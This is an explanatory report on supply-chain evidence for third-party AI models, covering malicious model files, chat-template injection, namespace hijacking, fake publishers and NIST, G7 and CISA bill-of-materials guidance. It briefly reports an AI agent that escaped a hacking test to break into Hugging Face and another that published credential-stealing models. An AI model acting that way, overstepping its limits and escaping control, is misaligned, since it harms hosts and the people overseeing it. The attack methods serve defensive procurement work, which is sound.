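# Supply-chain evidence for third-party AI models: bills of materials, model cards and build attestations before access to sensitive systems

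## What can go wrong when an outside model is given access?

Supply-chain evidence for an AI model is the set of records, signatures and test results a customer can use to judge where the model came from, whether anyone has altered it since, and how its developer built it. The idea comes from software security. Most programs contain libraries that outsiders wrote, so a company that installs a program also installs the mistakes in those libraries and sometimes malware. AI models are now another component that outsiders supply. An organisation usually downloads a model from a public hub or rents one from a vendor, then connects it to mailboxes, customer records, source code or payment systems.

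The evidence matters most just before someone connects an outside model to a *sensitive system*, meaning one whose data, credentials or actions would cause serious harm if misused. Examples include a hospital's patient records, a bank's payment queue and the accounts of a company's administrators. Whoever makes the connection has to decide what evidence to require first, and what to do with a model whose vendor has none.

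### What a delivery contains

A third-party model arrives as a folder of files. The largest hold the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that the developer's training run produced and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A configuration file records the shape of the network, so that software can put each weight in its place. The tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces, since the network computes only with numbers. The chat template is a small program that combines the conversation and any standing instructions into the exact text the model reads before each reply. Some publishers add loading code, their own Python files that prepare the model for use. These five parts make up the *model artefact*. To run it, the customer also needs runtime libraries such as PyTorch or llama.cpp, which usually come from third parties with supply chains of their own.

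A model's weights are the hardest part to inspect. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) explains that ordinary software holds a piece of sensitive information at a particular place in memory, whereas a neural network spreads what it has learned over all its weights. A reviewer can read a suspicious line of code and see what it does, but can't tell a suspicious weight from any other by looking at it.

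How much of a model the customer can examine depends on how it is delivered. With an *open-weight model*, the customer can download the weights, run them on its own machines, scan the files, keep a copy and refuse updates, but it also brings anything hidden in the files into its own network. A *hosted model* runs on the vendor's servers, and the customer reaches it only through an interface. None of the vendor's model files load on the customer's machines, which removes that danger, but the customer cannot see whether the vendor has changed a component, and it hands over every document it asks the model to read. The service also includes filters on inputs and outputs, databases that supply extra context, and systems that decide who may call the model. The Coalition for Secure AI treats each of these as a place where an attacker could get in. Cloud companies offer a mixture of the two arrangements.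 Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry let a customer pick an open-weight model from a catalogue and deploy it on rented machines without handling the files.

### Steps of access

"Access" covers several different grants. An insurer's claims department might make them one at a time.

| Step | What the insurer lets the model do | What a bad model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Read ordinary data | Answer questions from published policy terms | Give wrong or slanted answers |
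| Read sensitive data | Summarise claimants' medical reports | Reveal private details to the wrong person |
| Call tools | Search the claims database, look things up on the web | Send private text out inside a search query |
| Write to systems | Update a claim, send a letter | Approve a false claim, destroy records |
| Hold credentials | Log in with its own password or key | Act wherever the key works, with no person in between |

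Some kinds of access raise the risk more than others, especially in combination. A model that reads only public text can do little harm beyond giving wrong answers. But if it can both read private files and search the web, it can leak the contents of those files through its search queries, even without write permission.

These limits apply to actions triggered by the model's answers, but not to a program hidden in the model artefact. Such a program runs with the permissions of the machine that loads the artefact, often before the model produces any output.

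### Malicious code in the files

Many developers save models with Pickle, a Python tool that packs objects into a file and unpacks them later. Unpacking the file can run Python code chosen by whoever made it. Hugging Face, the best-known public hub for sharing models, warns of this risk in its documentation and scans uploads for it.

On 6 February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs (2025) announced that it had found a way past the scanner used on the hub. Two models there contained malicious code, and the hub had not marked either as unsafe. The code in each opened a connection from the victim's machine to an attacker's server, through which the attacker could issue commands.

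ReversingLabs gave two explanations for the miss. Whoever uploaded the models had compressed them with an unusual method, which probably kept the scanner from examining them. The files were also damaged, and the scanner checked that a file was well formed before it looked for dangerous functions, so a fault made it report an error and overlook the functions. Pickle executes instructions as it reads them, without checking the whole file first, so code at the front of the file has already run by the time the fault stops the process. The company reproduced this with harmless samples of its own.

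The practical damage was probably small. The odd compression also prevented PyTorch's standard loading function from opening the two models, which fits ReversingLabs's view that they looked more like a test of a method than a campaign. ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed the scanner. ReversingLabs sells a rival detection product and so had a reason to emphasize the find, but Hugging Face's change supports its claim that the scanner was flawed.

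Attackers have since bypassed the scanner in other ways. A configuration file can make the customer's software run the publisher's loading code if the customer has enabled an option to trust such code. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by the security company JFrog, an AI agent used this method on 24 November 2026 to publish fake models that stole credentials. One contained no weights, and the hub displayed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Scanners and file formats that cannot carry code reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

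### Altered weights

An attacker who can change a model's weights can make it misbehave without adding a hidden program. The usual worry is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model otherwise answers normally, so a customer who tries it for a week may notice nothing. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, backed by eight national security agencies, describes such changes as hard to detect before testing because the models are complex.

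Attackers have many opportunities to tamper with a model before it is deployed. Different teams usually handle training, fine-tuning and deployment, and the weights sit in storage between those stages. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that if storage permissions are too loose, a malicious insider could alter the weights, and every application built on the model would inherit the change. An attacker can also influence the weights earlier by planting poisoned examples in the training data.

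The danger from a model's weights is so far better argued than documented, at least on public hubs, where attackers have found other parts of the artefact easier to change. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. It found five malicious models in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. Three had chat templates that inserted a false instruction to download and run a script when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The instruction was aimed at models with control of a computer.

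The other two came from an account called Mir2k. They contained a Windows program for controlling the victim's machine remotely, stored in a part of the file that loading software never reads. On 26 November, after publication, the account rewrote both chat templates so that the model began each answer with a command for the user to run, which started the hidden program. This required no change to the weights, and a customer who had tested either model earlier in the month would have done so with a different template.

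The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026) puts the figure at 2,807 two days later, by which time Hugging Face had taken all five down. These figures overstate the number of people who downloaded the models, since one person can download a file many times. Five in 3.27 million is also a poor guide to how common bad models are, because Düzgün, who publishes a free tool for finding such files, was looking for particular tricks in a single format.

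### A false publisher

An attacker may not need to tamper with a trusted model if customers will accept a malicious one under the same name. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal details in text (The Hacker News, 2026). A copy soon appeared on Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that on 7 May the security company found a loading script there that fetched a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The copy's model card (the document in which a developer describes a model) was almost identical to OpenAI's and even included the link to OpenAI's real model card.

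The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers those numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had machine-generated names that followed one of two patterns. The company also found a near-identical script in six repositories under another account, all uploaded on 24 April. Neither popularity nor a well-written model card was useful evidence in this case.

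Here a careful reader could at least have noticed the wrong account name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), published on 3 September 2025 by Unit 42, the threat-research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that the right account name may be no safer. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name followed by the model's name, and programs use that pair to fetch it. When an author deletes the account, anyone may register its name and upload a different model under the same two names.

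Whether customers notice that a model has been replaced depends on how its author removed the original. If the author deleted the account, programs that request the model fail with an error until somebody takes over the name. If the author first transferred the model to a new account, perhaps after a merger, the hub redirects old requests to the new address and programs keep working. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirection breaks and the same requests return the stranger's model, with no interruption to alert customers.

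To test this, the researchers searched the catalogues of Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry for models whose authors had left Hugging Face. They registered some of the abandoned names and uploaded models containing code that gave them control of the machine on deployment. The attack worked on both platforms, but what the hidden code could do depended on the environment it ran in. On Google's platform, the researchers reached an isolated container with limited scope. On Microsoft's, they obtained the permissions of the endpoint, the service that runs the model, which gave them initial access to the user's cloud environment.

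Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects, several of them well known, that fetched models under names that others could re-register. The two researchers only demonstrated the method and report no criminal use of it. Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for orphaned models and blocks their deployment. The researchers say that anyone who fetches models by name alone is still at risk. They advise customers to request one fixed version of a model and, for sensitive uses, to keep a checked copy in their own storage.

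### A careless or compromised vendor

A genuine publisher may still be the weak point. In Unit 42's research, the publishers had only closed accounts they no longer needed. Others leave storage systems open or laptops unlocked, and some are breached despite reasonable care. *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face confirmed a break-in by an AI agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*, the agent, driven by OpenAI models, had escaped from a test of its hacking skills and went to the hub to look for solutions to the test. It could have reached the systems that hold source code. Hugging Face found no unauthorised release and no affected public artefact, so its customers seem to have been unaffected. Still, a hub that stores millions of models is an attractive target for anyone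 who wants to alter them.

With a hosted model, a break-in at the vendor also exposes the customer's data, even if nothing is wrong with the model itself. NCSC New Zealand cites several large data leaks in 2025 that began with compromised third-party services. It notes that AI systems are attractive targets because they collect and store so much personal data in one place.

### Hash, signature, provenance, attestation

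Most defences against these failures try to establish either a model's origin or its *integrity*, meaning that the artefact has not changed since a stated point. Four terms recur in these defences.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Under SHA-256, a common method, it is 64 characters long whatever the file's size, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. A customer who recorded the hash on the day of approval can recompute it later to check whether the file has changed. The recorded hash has to come from a safe source, because an attacker who controls a download page can post a matching hash beside a bad file. In the fake Privacy Filter, the function that fetched the malware had a name that suggested an integrity check.

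A *signature* shows that the holder of a secret key vouched for an exact set of bytes. The signer computes a hash of the artefact and processes it with the secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature does not show that the signer is honest or competent. NCSC New Zealand cautions that hashes and signatures on training data verify a file against its source but cannot detect what happened to it before publication, and the same limit applies to models.

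*Provenance* is the record of who made an artefact, from what and by what steps. For a model, it might list the datasets, the earlier model the developer started from, the training code and the dates. The record can be a paragraph typed by a salesperson or a log generated by the build machines during the build, and the log deserves more trust.

An *attestation* is a signed statement of fact in a form that software can check. A *build attestation* states how, where and from what inputs an artefact was built. A *remote attestation* is a report of the software a distant machine has loaded, signed by that machine's hardware. It gives the customer of a hosted model stronger evidence than the vendor's word.

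### Four questions

A customer can sort all this evidence by the question it answers.

- Who made it? Proof of the publisher's identity would have exposed the false Privacy Filter, and a stranger at an abandoned address could not have produced it.
- Has it changed? A stored hash would have revealed that Mir2k's files were no longer the ones a customer had approved.
- How was it made? The vendor knows, and so may someone who watched the vendor's machines at work. A customer who holds only the finished files can recover very little of it.
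- How does it behave? A genuine, unaltered model from a careful vendor can still mishandle a medical report or obey an instruction buried in an email, and no signature on the files will show it.

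## What do NIST and other authorities tell a buyer to ask for?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards and guidance, has no single checklist for buying an AI model, so a buyer has to put one together from several documents. The oldest predate the wide use of AI models and cover technology suppliers in general, while the newer ones each cover a different part of the problem for AI. Security agencies outside the United States have also published advice, some of it more direct than NIST's.

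Almost all of this guidance is voluntary for private companies. The law requires evidence in only a few cases, and even then the buyer may have no right to see it.

### Checks on any technology supplier

The general method comes from NIST SP 800-161, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022). It starts from the problem that buyers can see little of how suppliers develop and deliver their technology, so a product may turn out to be malicious, counterfeit or badly made. NIST wrote it for US federal agencies, but others may use it voluntarily.

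The method divides the work among three levels of an organisation. At the enterprise level, senior managers set strategy and policy. At the level of missions and business processes, the heads of particular activities apply that policy to what they buy. At the operational level, the people who run each system choose its safeguards. In an insurance company, for example, executives might rule that no model of unknown origin may handle medical reports. The head of claims would then decide which claims work needs a model, and the team that runs the claims database would check the model files when they arrive. A project team under pressure to launch is badly placed to decide how much risk the whole company should accept.

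An appendix lists security controls in 20 families, from access control to personnel security. Most come from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls. Three in the supply chain family bear most directly on evidence:

- *Provenance* (SR-4): the buyer keeps a valid record of where a component came from and of who has owned, held or changed it since.
- *Supplier assessments and reviews* (SR-6): the buyer examines the risks of each supplier and its product, and repeats the exercise at intervals it sets itself.
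- *Component authenticity* (SR-11): the buyer has procedures to detect counterfeit components, keep them out and report them.

A buyer has to adapt these controls to use them on a model. The component becomes the model artefact, a hash replaces the serial number, and the copy of Privacy Filter under the wrong account counts as a counterfeit. The adapted controls work well for authenticity but less well for provenance, because much of what matters in a model's history happened during the vendor's training run, before there was a finished file to trace.

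NIST made corrections to SP 800-161 on 1 November 2024. As of 12 November 2026, the project's news page, NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management*, listed no draft of a further revision. NIST revised a related guide, SP 800-18, on 30 June 2026. According to NIST's *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*, the new version covers three connected plans for a system, for security, privacy and supply chain risk. The supply chain plan is an obvious place for an agency to record what it knows about a model.

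A buyer with less time can start with SP 1326, a quick-start guide to checking suppliers. NIST (2026) published the final version on 8 July 2026, some 20 months after the draft. The guide sets out what NIST considers the minimum reasonable research into a potential supplier, for buyers who need a quick answer and have few people to find it. In it, Boyens, McWhite and Calloway (2026), in *NIST Cybersecurity Supply Chain Management*, divide the assessment into five components. They apply to technology suppliers of every kind. For a model vendor, they might turn into questions like these:

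| Component | A question for a model vendor |
|---|---|
| Foreign ownership, control or influence | Could a foreign government or parent company make the vendor alter the model or hand over customers' data? |
| Provenance | Who trained the model, where, and starting from whose earlier model? |
| Resilience | Could the customer keep working if the vendor failed or withdrew the model? |
| Foundational cyber practices | Who can change the stored weights, and does the vendor log each change? |
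| Supply chain tiers | Which companies supply the vendor's data, computing and software? |

NIST noted in the 2024 draft that public information alone can settle some of these points, while specialised tools may find more about others. A buyer can therefore begin before the vendor answers, and NIST advises learning about a supplier's risks before deciding to buy.

This exercise assesses the company but doesn't cover the model files. A vendor could pass easily even if the customer's engineers had downloaded an impostor's copy of its model. A small research group that signs its models and keeps excellent training logs could still do badly on resilience.

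### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) lists 12 risks of generative AI (models that produce text, images, sound or code) and suggests many voluntary actions to address them. Each action has a code that a buyer can cite in a policy or contract.

Section 2.12 covers the risk closest to supply chains, which is that a product may contain third-party datasets, models or libraries that were improperly obtained or never vetted. Ordinary software has this problem too, but NIST gives three reasons why generative AI makes it worse: the training data may be too large for people to check, large models are so hard to train that many products reuse the same few, and companies may build the models into many other products and devices. When such a product goes wrong, it can be hard to tell which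 component is at fault.

The actions most useful to a buyer are under GOVERN 6.1 (third parties), GOVERN 6.2 (failures in what third parties supply) and MANAGE 3.1 (monitoring third-party resources), along with two under GOVERN 1 on approval and record-keeping.

| Action | What NIST suggests the organisation do |
|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance, and apply them in a go/no-go decision before deployment |
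| GV-1.6-003 | Record in an inventory the underlying model, its version, how people reach it, where the data came from and any known problems |
| GV-6.1-004 | Write contracts that cover content ownership, usage rights, quality, security and the provenance of content |
| GV-6.1-005 | Assess suppliers according to the intended use, and keep monitoring them |
| GV-6.1-006 | Reserve the right to evaluate the vendor's processes and standards |
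| GV-6.1-007 | List every third party with access to the organisation's content, and keep lists of approved providers |
| GV-6.1-009 | Extend vendor checks to AI, including a search of incident and vulnerability databases |
| GV-6.2-003 | Prepare a plan for incidents in third-party AI, and rehearse it |
| GV-6.2-007 | Settle who is liable for incidents and for changes in the system over time, and ask for notice of serious incidents |
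| MG-3.1-002 | Test for supply chain risks such as poisoned data and malware |
| MG-3.1-005 | Review model cards and similar documents for third-party models |

Many companies sell products under their own name that run on another company's model, and the customer may never learn whose. To fill in the inventory's entry for the underlying model and its version, the customer has to find out. The customer can then use the inventory to identify which systems to check when a fault is reported in a particular model. But GV-1.6-002 lets an organisation define exemptions for generative AI embedded in other software. A wide exemption could leave out an email program's assistant, even though that assistant can read every mailbox in the company.

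A buyer can use the go/no-go action to insist on evidence. For example, the "assurance criteria" can include a rule that no model without a verified origin may access patient records. But NIST leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds. The advice on model cards is equally open, so a buyer who reads a nearly empty card has still followed it.

### What the profile means by provenance

Although NIST's profile mentions provenance many times, for the most part it doesn't tell buyers to establish where a model came from. Four of the ten actions under GOVERN 6.1 mention provenance, and all four refer to the provenance of content, meaning the text, pictures and recordings that go into AI systems or come out of them. GV-6.1-008, for instance, suggests records of the changes that third parties make to content, with sources and times. Such records help a buyer tell whether a photograph is genuine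 or machine-made, but not whether someone has altered a model's weights.

The emphasis reflects how NIST prepared the document, with input from a public working group that focused on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance. In an appendix, NIST attributes the interest in content to the spread of deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images and recordings that people may take for real. The appendix lists techniques such as watermarks and digital fingerprints for media.

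The profile does contain some advice on the origin of training data. The inventory entry can include a dataset's source, version and signatures, and MS-2.5-005 suggests verifying the provenance of training and test data. The profile contains much less on weights. MS-2.7-005 lists "model integrity verification" among the methods that can support content provenance. Among the third-party actions, only GV-6.2-005 mentions weights, and it concerns keeping spare copies of data.

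The main text never suggests a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. In Appendix A.1.3, NIST says that organisations *can* request SBOMs, along with service agreements and auditors' reports, as part of their ordinary checks on suppliers. NIST mentions digital signatures only for data and content, and does not suggest that buyers demand them with the model weights.

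The profile is not enough for a buyer who wants evidence about the artefact itself. A buyer could carry out every third-party action in good faith without comparing the downloaded weights with a hash from their publisher. A broad reading of the profile could still cover a tampered model, because GV-6.1-005 mentions detecting "unauthorized changes" and the tests in MG-3.1-002 would include a malware scan.

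### Where NIST does cover the weights

NIST published Special Publication 800-218A in July 2024, the same month as the profile. It adds practices for AI to the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's general set of good practices for writing software. Most of its advice is for companies that produce models or build systems around them, though NIST also intended it for their customers.

Several practices would produce the evidence a customer needs. Producers should protect weights and training data from unauthorised access and changes, and provide hashes or digital signatures for the model and its components. They should also track the model's provenance, including its libraries and training pipeline, and record which training data has no known origin. A company that builds on an existing model should verify that model's integrity and provenance, then scan and test it before use.

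A buyer can turn each of these into a question, such as whether the vendor publishes a hash for every release or which of its training data it can trace. Some answers will be only the vendor's own account, and SP 800-218A contains no scheme for certifying that a vendor follows it. A hash or signature is more useful because the buyer can check it.

NIST is revising the underlying framework. It released a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025, and its project page listed no final version as of 12 November 2026.

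Two newer NIST projects could eventually give buyers a more orderly list of what to ask for. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of control overlays for AI, which would adapt SP 800-53 controls to particular uses, such as an AI assistant or a system of autonomous agents. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST released both papers for comment, so a buyer should look for a later version before quoting either in a contract.

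### The eight-nation guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, gives buyers the plainest instruction. It published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States co-signed the guidance, and NCSC New Zealand publishes the same text.

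These agencies tell organisations to "require and maintain" both an SBOM and an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, which extends the idea to models, datasets and AI infrastructure. This goes considerably further than NIST's appendix, which offers the SBOM as one option among several. However, the agencies also accept "equivalent documentation" without defining it, so a vendor might offer a model card and treat that as sufficient. They also describe AI-specific bills of materials as still emerging. A buyer should therefore specify in advance which entries it expects, perhaps by referring to the minimum elements that the G7 and the US cyber security agency CISA have drawn up.

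Most of the risks in the guidance come with a key question that an organisation can put to its vendor. Among them:

- Where does the training data come from, and how does the vendor know that nobody has tampered with it?
- How does the vendor verify that a saved model is not compromised?
- How does it make sure that a model hides no malware?
- How does it keep the libraries around the model from introducing weaknesses?
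- How does it avoid risk from the poor security of its own suppliers?

These are good opening questions, but a salesperson can answer any of them with reassurance alone. The buyer learns more by asking for evidence it can inspect. For the saved model, that might be a signed hash and the name of the person or system that holds the signing key.

The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends steps that need little help from the vendor. It advises customers to prefer file formats that cannot run code, which would have stopped the Pickle attacks, and to check models with hashes and signatures. It also advises them to keep a registry of the exact versions they have verified, tested and approved, and to put each new version through the same process. A registry works well for an open-weight model, since the customer decides when to replace the files, but it works for a hosted model only if the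 vendor offers fixed versions and announces changes.

The agencies acknowledge that a trusted source lowers the risk without eliminating it, and that the effectiveness of the new scanning tools can be hard to verify. They also let each organisation decide which measures to put first. A small charity that uses a model to draft newsletters need not ask for the same documents as a hospital, and no regulator will fine either of them for departing from the guidance.

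### The rise and fall of a US requirement

For a few years, the US government required its agencies to collect evidence from software suppliers. The policy followed the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers hid malicious code in an update to a widely used network-management program. A presidential order of May 2021 led to new rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) recounts that OMB memoranda of 2022 and 2023 directed agencies to obtain attestations from vendors that they had followed NIST's guidance in developing their software. CISA drew up a common form and set up a central repository for the completed forms. The White House approved the form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB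 Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

The federal attestation form was a company's own declaration that it followed certain practices, so "attestation" had a looser meaning here than in *build attestation*. An agency could hold the company to the declaration but could not use it to tell whether a particular file was the one the vendor had built.

On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew both memoranda. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real security. OMB also objected that the old policy neglected insecure hardware and kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs. The Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*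 (2026).

SAFECode, an industry association concerned with secure software development, did not share OMB's view of the burden. Its head, Lipner, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the group did not find the attestation especially burdensome, and that its main concern was that the form covered only a subset of NIST's practices. In his view, a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the full framework and produce records along the way. This favours asking for the records themselves, since a vendor that already has them has little reason to offer only a signed promise.

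Each agency now sets its own requirements. According to Mayer Brown, agency heads remain responsible for the security of what their agencies use, and agencies must still keep inventories and assess risks. They may keep using the form and, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), may choose whether to request SBOMs. Morrison Foerster expects this ad hoc approach to create more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government. A model vendor could face strict demands from one department and almost none from another.

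A footnote in OMB's memorandum *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) is relevant to hosted models. It says that if an agency adopts a contract term on SBOMs, the term for a cloud platform should require the vendor to provide, on request, an SBOM of the "runtime production environment", meaning the software running on the vendor's servers. That SBOM may still omit the weights and training data, which ordinary SBOMs were never meant to cover. A private company can use the same clause and extend it to cover both.

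### The European duty

The European Union, by contrast, is requiring manufacturers to draw up SBOMs under its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024. The Act applies to "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU. The SBOM must be in a common machine-readable format and cover at least the components a product uses directly (its top-level dependencies), but not necessarily the components inside those. Under the Act's timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the SBOM duty takes effect on 11 December 2027.

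Under the Act, the manufacturer keeps the SBOM in its technical documentation and must produce it if a supervising authority makes a reasoned request. It may share the SBOM with customers but does not have to, so a customer who wants to see it still has to ask for it in the contract. From late 2027, a vendor within the Act's scope should have one to provide.

The Act also fits AI models imperfectly. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and this exemption covers many of the models on public hubs. The Act covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, but it may not cover a service that customers reach only through a website. Its minimum requirements for an SBOM are suited to ordinary software and do not explicitly include training data. The EU's AI Act imposes separate documentation duties on model developers.

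### Evidence and exclusion

Some official rules restrict AI models based on who made them, regardless of any SBOM, signature or other evidence the vendor can provide. In February 2025, Australia ordered its government departments to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from their systems. In the United States, a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing allows officials to order agencies to exclude or remove a named source's products.

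NIST's guide to checking suppliers, SP 1326, includes foreign ownership, control or influence as one of its five components, so a buyer can weigh it against the other four. For example, a company might run a foreign open-weight model on machines with no internet connection to work on public documents, but refuse the same developer's hosted service because customers' data would leave the country.

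Bans can also be hard to apply without good provenance. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, train it a little further and publish it under a new name. An organisation that must avoid a certain developer needs to know which model its vendor started from, and the product's label may not name it. The organisation also has to check whether a ban on a company's apps and web services covers a copy of that company's weights on the customer's own computers.

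## What does a bill of materials for an AI system reveal?

A bill of materials lists the parts in a product, including those its maker obtained from someone else. For an AI model, the list can include the earlier model its vendor started from, the training data and the libraries that run the finished model.

A customer uses a bill of materials mainly to find out whether something it has bought contains a part with a known problem. The entries are only claims by whoever compiled it, so the customer also needs to know which ones it can check.

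### The ordinary SBOM

The current baseline for software in general is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA and 17 partners from around the world published on 29 July 2026. It replaces a list that another US agency drew up in 2021. Nine of its 17 data fields describe the SBOM itself, including its author, date, version and signature. The other eight describe each component by its name, version, producer, licence, at least one identifier, a hash, the hash algorithm, and its relationship to the component that contains it.

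The identifier matters most for searching, because people write names inconsistently. A common kind is the package URL, such as `pkg:pypi/litellm` for the litellm package on PyPI, the public index of Python software. A program can search thousands of SBOMs for that string.

Ten of the 17 fields are new since 2021. The changes that help a buyer most are these:

- An SBOM should now contain a hash of each component, so that a customer can compare the file it received with the one on the list.
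- The 2021 version asked only for the components a product uses directly. The new one also asks for the components inside those, down to the bottom. This is more than the European Cyber Resilience Act requires.
- "Component producer" replaces "supplier name", which had proved ambiguous when a distributor stood between the maker and the customer. With a model from a public hub, "supplier" could have meant the developer, the person who uploaded a copy, or the hub.
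- Authors should state whether a missing entry is unknown to them or whether they are withholding it.

CISA intends the list to apply to AI software too, but adds no fields for it. CISA also lets SBOM authors leave out files that are not code. Model weights are numbers rather than code, so a vendor could provide a correct SBOM for a chatbot that lists every Python library but omits the model.

### The G7's additions for AI

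The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group addressed this gap in May 2026 with *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, a joint document from the seven countries' cyber agencies. It sets out 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, that supplement the general elements.

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill itself: author, date, tool, signature |
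| System level properties | 9 | The whole product: its components, where data flows, how the vendor uses customers' data |
| Models | 13 | Each model in the product |
| Datasets properties | 10 | The data behind each model |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security contacts, known vulnerabilities |
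| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as uptime |

The system cluster is especially useful for a hosted model because its data-flow element covers the outside services that the product calls, including web searches. An insurer could learn from it that claimants' details will leave the vendor's servers.

The Models cluster contains most of what a buyer would want to know about the artefact.

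| Element | What it holds | What a buyer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The producer's name for the model | Match the bill to the product on offer |
| Identifier | A package URL or similar reference | Find the exact model and search databases for it |
| Version | The producer's version label | See whether the version it tested is the one delivered |
| Timestamp | Date of the latest update | Notice a change since approval |
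| Producer | The companies that trained or fine-tuned it | Run a supplier check on each, or apply a ban |
| Description | Abilities, known limits, earlier models, required libraries | Find out which model the vendor started from |
| Hash value | Fingerprint of the weights or other model files | Recompute it and compare |
| Hash algorithm | For example, SHA-256 | Use the right method for that comparison |
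| Properties | Type of network, number of parameters | Compare with the configuration file |
| Input-output properties | Kinds of data, tokenizer, length of text the model can take | Try the model and see |
| Training properties | Training techniques, often as a link | Ask who carried out each stage |
| Licence | Terms of use, and whether the weights, data or training method are open | Check that the terms permit the planned use |
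| External references | Links to the model card, papers and other documents | Read the developer's fuller account |

CISA wants a single producer for each component, but the G7 list allows several, which suits AI because one company often trains a model and another adapts it. A buyer who must avoid a particular developer should check both the producer and the description, since a vendor might name only itself as producer and mention the base model in the description.

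The hash element may cover "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so a vendor can satisfy it with a hash of the weights alone. That hash would not reveal a change to a chat template stored in a separate file. Buyers should ask for a hash of every file in the delivery.

The Datasets cluster is harder to check.

| Element | What it holds | What a buyer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
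| Name | The creator's name for the dataset | Look for public reports of problems |
| Description | Its purpose, such as training or testing | Notice data that served for both, which would flatter the test results |
| Content | Subject and format | Judge whether it suits the task |
| Identifier | A web address or other unique reference | Obtain a copy, if the data is public |
| Hash | Fingerprint of the dataset | Check that copy |
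| Provenance | Sources, collection, cleaning, labelling | Ask about sources that outsiders could have tampered with |
| Statistical properties | Averages, ranges and similar figures | Recompute them from a copy |
| Sensitivity | Whether it includes personal, medical, copyrighted or other sensitive data | Anticipate legal and privacy trouble |
| Dependency relationship | Tools and earlier datasets behind it | Trace a flaw found in an earlier dataset |
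| Licence | Terms of use | See whether the vendor could lawfully train a commercial model on it |

Vendors rarely share private training data, so the customer has only a description for much of this cluster. The customer can still put that description in the contract and hold the vendor to it.

The working group also considered how much a system makes decisions by itself, but decided against listing it as a separate element. Buyers therefore have to ask for this information separately, and it would be useful to anyone about to give a model credentials or write access.

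### CycloneDX and SPDX

Two file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are widely used for these lists, and CISA advises organisations to accept either. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and is an ISO standard, while CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, and is an Ecma standard. Both formats first covered ordinary software and added AI later.

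CycloneDX records a model's licence, links and hash in the same kind of component record it uses for a library, and adds a model-card section for the AI details. SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI models and datasets. Each model and dataset gets its own entry, and the author links them with relationships such as "trained on". If a dataset later turns out to contain poisoned examples, these links make it easy to search for every model trained on it.

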